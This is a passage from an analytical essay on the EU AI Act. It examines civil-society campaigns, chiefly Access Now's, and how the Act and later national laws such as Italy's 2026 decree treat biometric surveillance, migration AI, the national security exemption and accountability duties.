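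The Parliament had gained a good deal compared with the Commission's draft, which would have banned only one of the five practices in the table, real-time RBI by police, and that with exceptions. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a legal study, notes that the final list of prohibitions is longer than the original one and says that groups such as Access Now, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch played an important role in safeguarding fundamental rights. But Breton's phrase is inaccurate, because Article 5 permits live identification in three kinds of case, which makes its rule on the practice a restriction, even if a strict one. Access Now's "guidebook" is also exaggerated, since a country that passes no law of its own may not use the exceptions.

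Access Now's warning about the technical meetings proved correct within weeks. The deal had limited retrospective facial recognition to the pursuit of serious cross-border crimes, according to the campaign coalition Reclaim Your Face in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*. The coalition reported that governments, led by France, then got the Parliament to delete that limit, although Spain had promised no substantive changes after 8 December. In Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*, Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of the Parliament, complained that police would now be able to search recordings without court approval. Article 26(10) largely supports both complaints. It kept an authorisation procedure, but an administrative body can give the approval, police can ask for it afterwards, and a first identification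 needs none.

### Enforcement and national laws since February 2025

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on them two days later (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, they treat the safety and medical exceptions to the emotion recognition ban as narrow, which partly addresses Access Now's concern. That reading would make it harder for a school to justify an aggression detector, though a court could take a different view.

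A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that many authorities share enforcement. The fines may matter less for police, since the Act lets each country decide how far its public bodies can be fined.

The duties for recordings do not apply yet, because Article 26 belongs to the rules for high-risk systems, which the AI Omnibus postponed to December 2027. Police forces that already have a retrospective system may have until August 2030 to comply. Until then, data protection law is the main EU safeguard. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, written before the delay, argued that states could not use post RBI at all until they had updated their national laws. Article 26(10) does not seem to support this. It allows states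 to pass stricter laws but, unlike Article 5, does not make a national law a condition of use.

The line between live and retrospective use has therefore become very important. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that bans Pride marches and lets police use facial recognition to identify people who attend them. Attendance is punishable by a fine, far below the four-year sentence threshold that Article 5 sets for identifying suspects live. But Article 5's ban does not apply if police match the faces later from recordings. The Act counts short delays as "real-time" to prevent evasion, but it does not say how long a delay makes a search retrospective.

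Italy's government tried to use the same distinction in 2026. Its draft decree had one article on real-time RBI, which mostly repeated the Act's exceptions, and another on existing CCTV. The second would have let police collect the biometric data of everyone passing through sensitive places, such as squares and stadiums, and keep it for seven days in case a crime occurred. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) reports the government's argument that collection and recognition were separate stages, and that biometric processing would begin only after an offence. This resembles Leufer's example, except that the footage would be prepared in advance.

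The Italian data protection authority found the list of places too broad and wanted the text to say explicitly that analysis could happen only after a crime. Benifei, who had defended the 2023 deal, said the decree risked allowing mass collection of biometric data "contrary to the spirit of European legislation". A Commission spokesperson said at the end of July that the EU did not want AI to monitor people's daily movements in public spaces, and called this "a clear prohibition".

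The government approved the decree on 4 August with some changes, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). In *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, Vinciguerra (2026) describes the facial recognition scheme as intact but with more safeguards, including checks by both a prosecutor and a judge and no permanent biometric archive.

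A public prosecutor decides whether to authorise live identification, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*. The authorisation must name the area and the people sought, and lasts up to fifteen days, with an extension of fifteen more. If police act without authorisation, they must switch off the system and delete the data, except for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". In July, the data protection authority asked the government to define that exception in law, but the government's draft, approved in August, referred only to an existing decree on police data.

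The rules applied from 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The next day, McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026) reported Italy's deployment and said the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency was monitoring concerns about live facial recognition across Europe.

Events at Rome's Olympic stadium offer some support for the prediction that the Act would legitimise surveillance. A system there could compare a suspect's face with those of all the spectators. The interior minister told the Senate in March 2025 that the system complied with privacy rules, but the data protection authority challenged it about two months later and the ministry suspended it. Before the final text of the August decree appeared, IrpiMedia (2026) reported that the decree might provide the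 legal basis the system had lacked. If it does, a law passed to implement the AI Act will have revived a practice that data protection law had stopped. Still, the Act did not require Italy to permit any of this, and the Commission relied on the Act when it objected to the draft decree.

The EU has since added bans to Article 5, but not in the areas where Access Now lost in 2023. From 2 December 2026, the AI Omnibus prohibits AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudifier" apps, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Companies may not sell systems for these purposes or systems that lack reasonable safeguards against them, and deployers may not use a system to produce such content, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026).

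The Commission had not proposed these bans. The Council introduced them in its negotiating mandate of March 2026, and the Parliament included a similar ban on non-consensual intimate content, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). This time the governments themselves were asking for a ban, and it did not reduce their police forces' surveillance powers.

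## Migration control, national security and public accountability

Access Now won less on migration than on any of its other demands in 2023. The final Act bans none of the migration systems that Access Now had singled out, and it does not apply its high-risk requirements to systems that forecast migration. It sets lighter transparency rules for police and migration authorities than for other public bodies, and it does not cover systems used only for national security.

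### The migration demands

Access Now set out the demands in a joint statement on 6 December 2022, the day the Council adopted its mandate. It drafted the statement with EDRi, the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM) and the Refugee Law Lab at York University, and more than 160 organisations signed it. The text appears in Statewatch's *The EU Artifical Intelligence Act must protect people on the move*.

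The signatories wanted to ban predictive systems "when used to interdict, curtail and prevent migration", and automated assessments of whether a migrant might break the law or threaten security. They argued that such assessments judge people on things they cannot change. They said forecasts help EU governments get neighbouring countries to stop people before they can claim asylum. They also wanted to ban remote biometric identification at borders and around detention facilities, as well as emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

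The signatories asked for high-risk status for mobile fingerprint scanners, drones and thermal cameras at borders, and migration forecasts in general. They also wanted AI in the EU's large migration databases to meet the same rules as any other high-risk system. These databases include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, and ETIAS, which screens travellers who do not need a visa. The Commission's draft had largely exempted AI in these databases.

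In February 2023 the same four groups launched the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition to press the Parliament's committees on these points, according to Scoop's *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move*. The Parliament's June mandate put border surveillance and forecasting on the high-risk list and banned emotion recognition at borders, but did not ban risk assessments of individual migrants or forecasts used to stop people from moving.

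The coalition appealed to policymakers again on 20 September, during the trilogue. Access Now's *EU policymakers: regulate police technology!* had 115 signatories, including about twenty individuals, mostly academics. It combined the demands on migration with those on policing and national security because authorities in all three fields have far more power than the people they watch.

In the annex in Amnesty International's *EU policymakers*, the signatories told negotiators article by article which clauses to keep and which to reject. For example, they wanted to keep the Parliament's entries on border surveillance and forecasting, and to reject a Council recital that excluded border areas from the definition of publicly accessible spaces. They also asked for a ban on software that detects suspicious behaviour in public. The ban had strong support in the Parliament's plenary, according to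 the annex, but did not get into the Parliament's mandate.

The statement's central argument was that the data behind these systems reflect past discrimination so deeply that "all such systems will reinforce such outcomes". The signatories pointed to mounting evidence of harm, but evidence about some systems cannot prove a claim about all of them. Niovi Vavoula, a migration law scholar who had signed the 2022 statement, was more cautious in Verfassungsblog's *Regulating AI at Europe’s Borders* (2024), writing that AI could make decisions more neutral and consistent, and so potentially reduce discrimination, but that biased algorithms could do the opposite.

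### Forecasts made without personal data

Suppose a government uses AI to predict how many people will reach one of its islands by boat next month. The model uses weather records, conflict reports and past arrival figures, but no information about any individual. If it predicts few arrivals, the government may move interpreters and caseworkers elsewhere. If many people then arrive, they may wait weeks to lodge an asylum claim. If the model predicts many arrivals, the government may ask the country across the water to patrol the harbour where the boats set out. Someone with a good claim might then never reach the island to make it.

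During the trilogue, opponents of the Parliament's clause argued that predictive systems should not be high-risk if they use no personal data, according to the coalition's autumn review, published by Amnesty International. Such a forecast does not assess individuals, and officials decide what to do with it. It can also help asylum seekers, since a government that expects them can prepare beds and staff.

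The absence of personal data is a weak reason on its own, because Annex III also covers AI safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity, which need not process personal data either. A better reason is that people make several decisions between the forecast and the harm, and a government could make the same bad decisions using a spreadsheet.

The duties on high-risk systems would have helped with only part of the problem. Testing and documentation might have caught the forecast that was too low, but they would not have protected the person in the harbour, because the forecast in that case may have been accurate. This is why the coalition also wanted a ban. The ban would have been difficult to enforce, because the same prediction can go to the officials who plan reception centres and to those who plan patrols.

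### What the Act says about migration

| Use of AI | Coalition's demand | Parliament's mandate | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risk that an individual migrant poses | Ban | High-risk | High-risk |
| Forecasts for stopping people on the way | Ban | High-risk | Not listed |
| Other migration forecasts | High-risk | High-risk | Not listed |
| Drones, towers and cameras that detect people at borders | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
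| Hand-held face and fingerprint scanners | High-risk | High-risk | Not listed as such, though border uses may be covered |
| AI in the large migration databases | Same rules as other systems | Covered after a grace period | Existing systems must comply by the end of 2030 |

Annex III lists four migration uses: lie detectors and similar tools, risk assessments of individuals, help with examining asylum, visa and residence applications, and systems that detect, recognise or identify people. The last entry, which excludes the verification of travel documents, was the coalition's main gain on migration. A note in the Council's text for the final trilogue, published with Henning's *The Member States' Wish List*, marks the clause as the Commission's wording, based on the Parliament's proposal.

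The European Commission's guidance page *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives examples of which systems are high-risk. A surveillance tower is high-risk if it flags people approaching a land border so that a patrol can respond. A system that forecasts migration flows from aggregate data is not high-risk, provided nobody can identify individuals from the data. If an authority applies group statistics, such as overstay rates on a particular route, to a named traveller, the combination becomes high-risk.

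Some of the examples are similar but classified differently. Software that flags a car's unusually long journey is high-risk if it produces an alert about a named traveller, but not if it only sends the car to a general inspection lane, even if guards then routinely check the passengers. The passengers may find it hard to tell which has happened.

After the vote, the coalition complained that the high-risk list omits biometric identification at close range. In the autumn of 2023 it had expected negotiators to list all biometric identification, but the general entry in Annex III covers only remote systems. The Commission's guidance does, however, treat facial recognition for identity checks at a border crossing as high-risk under the migration entry. The same reasoning could cover a fingerprint scanner that border guards use to identify people, although the Commission does not give that example.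 No similar entry covers a scanner that a police officer uses in a city street.

The Article 5 ban on live facial recognition does not apply at the border because it covers only "publicly accessible spaces". The Council had excluded border control areas from that term, as Biometric Update's *AI Act leaves asylum seekers unprotected* reported just after the deal, and the final recitals keep the exclusion. Border guards can therefore use the technology there without meeting one of the three exceptions that police must meet in a public square.

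The databases have the longest grace period. AI components in service before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. This is still better for the coalition than the Commission's draft. Legislators described the deadline in the European Commission's *Recital 177* as an exceptional step "in light of public accountability". Vavoula considered the delay understandable because the EU was still connecting the databases to one another.

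Vavoula illustrates the consequences with a repository that will compile statistics from across the databases, probably using AI. Its data are anonymous, so data protection law does not apply, and the AI Act may not apply before 2030. The Commission's reading suggests that the repository could stay outside the high-risk tier even after that if it produces only aggregate figures.

In 2026, the AI Omnibus left the compliance date for the databases unchanged. It moved the general start of the Annex III rules to December 2027, which shortened the databases' period of special treatment, but only because everyone else now has longer to comply.

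### The national security exemption

Governments could defend the Council's exclusion of national security by pointing to the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The coalition replied that the treaty divides powers between the EU and its members, and does not exempt everything a government calls national security from EU law.

Case law partly supports the coalition's claim that the exemption breaches the treaties. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a British law that made telecoms companies pass data to the intelligence agencies, and held that a government cannot escape EU law merely because a measure serves national security. But that case concerned a law that already applied to the companies. The ruling does not clearly prevent legislators from leaving national security out of a new law, so the coalition's claim remains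 open to argument.

In Amnesty International's open letter of 27 September 2023, *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, Access Now and dozens of other organisations pointed out that national security has no commonly accepted definition and that some EU countries had used the spyware Pegasus against journalists and opposition politicians. They accepted that security could sometimes justify an exception, but wanted authorities to assess each case against the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

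The Parliament and the Commission offered a compromise that would only restate the division of powers in the treaties. According to press reports cited in the coalition's autumn review, most governments resisted, notably France and Germany. The text the Council presented at the final trilogue nevertheless came close to the compromise. It said that the Act would not affect national powers over security, but it excluded outright only systems for "military or defence purposes".

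The final Act again excluded national security from its scope. Article 2(3), reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, exempts AI that companies sell or authorities use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of body, including private contractors. An intelligence service that scans faces at a demonstration needs neither authorisation under Article 5 nor a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

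The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. According to the recitals, if police later use the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. *A dangerous precedent* (2024), by the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, therefore reads the law too broadly when it warns that the exemption could in theory cover any matter of migration or policing. But the limit may not work in practice. In its 2024 analysis, published by Amnesty International, the coalition complained that countries lack clear procedures for checking whether a threat is real and serious enough to justify the system.

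### Impact assessments, registration and complaints

The coalition had more success with its demands on accountability, at least outside policing and migration. The Commission's draft did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment. The final Act requires one from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most other private deployers are not covered, so a private employer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants does not have to assess its effect on their rights.

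The coalition claimed the fundamental rights impact assessment as a success but doubted that it would prevent much harm. Deployers must list the risks and say what they will do if those risks materialise, but the Act does not explicitly require them to judge whether the risks are acceptable or to prevent them where possible. Late in the talks, negotiators also removed a requirement to involve outside groups and the people affected, so a welfare office, for example, can assess its fraud detection system without hearing from claimants.

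The AI Omnibus made the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) easier in 2026. According to the European Union's official text, a deployer whose data protection impact assessment already meets one of the FRIA obligations may refer to that assessment or copy the relevant parts into the FRIA. The EU's AI Office must also provide a questionnaire template, including through an automated tool. Although the change nominally removes only duplicate work, a deployer might rely too heavily on an assessment that concentrates on personal data and neglect other rights, such as access to housing or a fair hearing.

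The Commission wanted only providers to register high-risk systems in the EU database. The coalition helped persuade negotiators that public authorities should also register their use of these systems, with summaries of their fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments. Private deployers do not have to register their use.

The Council wanted to exempt police, migration and asylum authorities from registration, while the Parliament wanted them to register publicly. A Commission proposal settled the dispute with the closed section of the database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can access under Article 49(4). Vavoula notes that the registering authorities enter less information there and can leave out the training data and the summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

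This gives regulators more than the Council's mandate would have, since they can at least find out which systems exist, but journalists, lawyers and migrants gain nothing. For example, an asylum seeker's lawyer cannot look up whether the authority that rejected the claim uses AI to assess credibility.

Some secrecy may be justified, because smugglers could adapt if they knew how a stretch of border was monitored. But a public entry could name the authority and the system's purpose without disclosing where or when the authority uses it. Negotiators discussed this kind of partial publication in autumn 2023, but the final text does not provide for it. Rodelli told Computer Weekly in 2024 that the secrecy would empower states to use AI first against racialised people and then, most likely, against human rights defenders, journalists and political opponents.

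The same authorities also obtained an exception from a human oversight rule. Normally, two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Police and migration authorities can skip the second check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The September statement had asked negotiators to reject this exception. Vavoula points out that a false match in this field can lead to detention or removal from the country, which is a good reason to require more checking there.

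The coalition wanted a separate part of the Act on the rights of affected people but got a shorter chapter on remedies. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to a market surveillance authority, and someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation.

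The coalition wrote in 2024 that public interest organisations could not lodge complaints. This seems to be wrong, because Article 85 gives the right to any "natural or legal person", and an organisation is a legal person. The chapter does lack a general right for an organisation to represent the people affected. The right to an explanation would also not help the person in the harbour, who received no individual decision to ask about.

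The Parliament wanted to stop EU companies from exporting AI systems that the Act bans within the EU. The Commission and the Council replied that this belonged in the EU's export rules. The coalition considered those rules ineffective and warned that they would leave governments free to approve such sales. The final Act does not ban these exports.

### The verdicts of March and April 2024

The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. Access Now's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a press release issued the same day, called it "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement". The organisation objected to the secrecy for police and migration authorities, the national security exemption and a separate regime for migrants, as well as the weak bans and the Article 6 filter. It promised to push for the strongest possible implementation of the "few rights-protecting tools" in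 the Act.

Leufer said in the release that EU officials had "set the lowest bar possible". Access Now was measuring the Act against the Parliament's mandate, which makes its disappointment easier to understand, but the claim is hard to defend as a comparison with other countries. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere had mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules.

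The coalition's analysis of 3 April, to which Leufer and Rodelli both contributed, is more useful because it goes through the demands one by one. The coalition counts the FRIA, registration by public authorities and the new remedies as gains, though incomplete ones. It also welcomes accessibility requirements for high-risk systems and the requirement that providers of general-purpose AI models document energy consumption. It criticises the partial bans at length but calls them "an important signal" that the EU is willing to prohibit some uses of AI.

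Its judgement on migration is much harsher, and in places it goes too far. It says that none of the bans "meaningfully apply" there. Yet the ban on social scoring has no exception for migration authorities, and the Commission's guidance says it could cover a system that ranks visa applicants if the system scores their general behaviour over time and across different contexts. The analysis also says that providers need not register exempted systems they supply to police and migration authorities, but providers must register these systems in the closed section.

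Fathallah (2026), a University of Cambridge researcher outside the coalition, reaches much the same conclusion in *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI*. Fathallah argues that border AI depends on collecting migrants' data, predicting their movements and testing new technology on them, and that the Act fails to restrain any of these practices. For instance, authorities can register real-world tests in the closed section, so migrants may not learn that they were part of one. Fathallah did not sign the 2022 or September 2023 statements but draws on campaigners' analyses and borrows their phrase "parallel legal framework", so the article adds an argument more than new evidence. It also describes the collection of migrants' data in border zones as "unregulated", although Annex III classifies systems that identify people there as high-risk and data protection law already applies to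 them.
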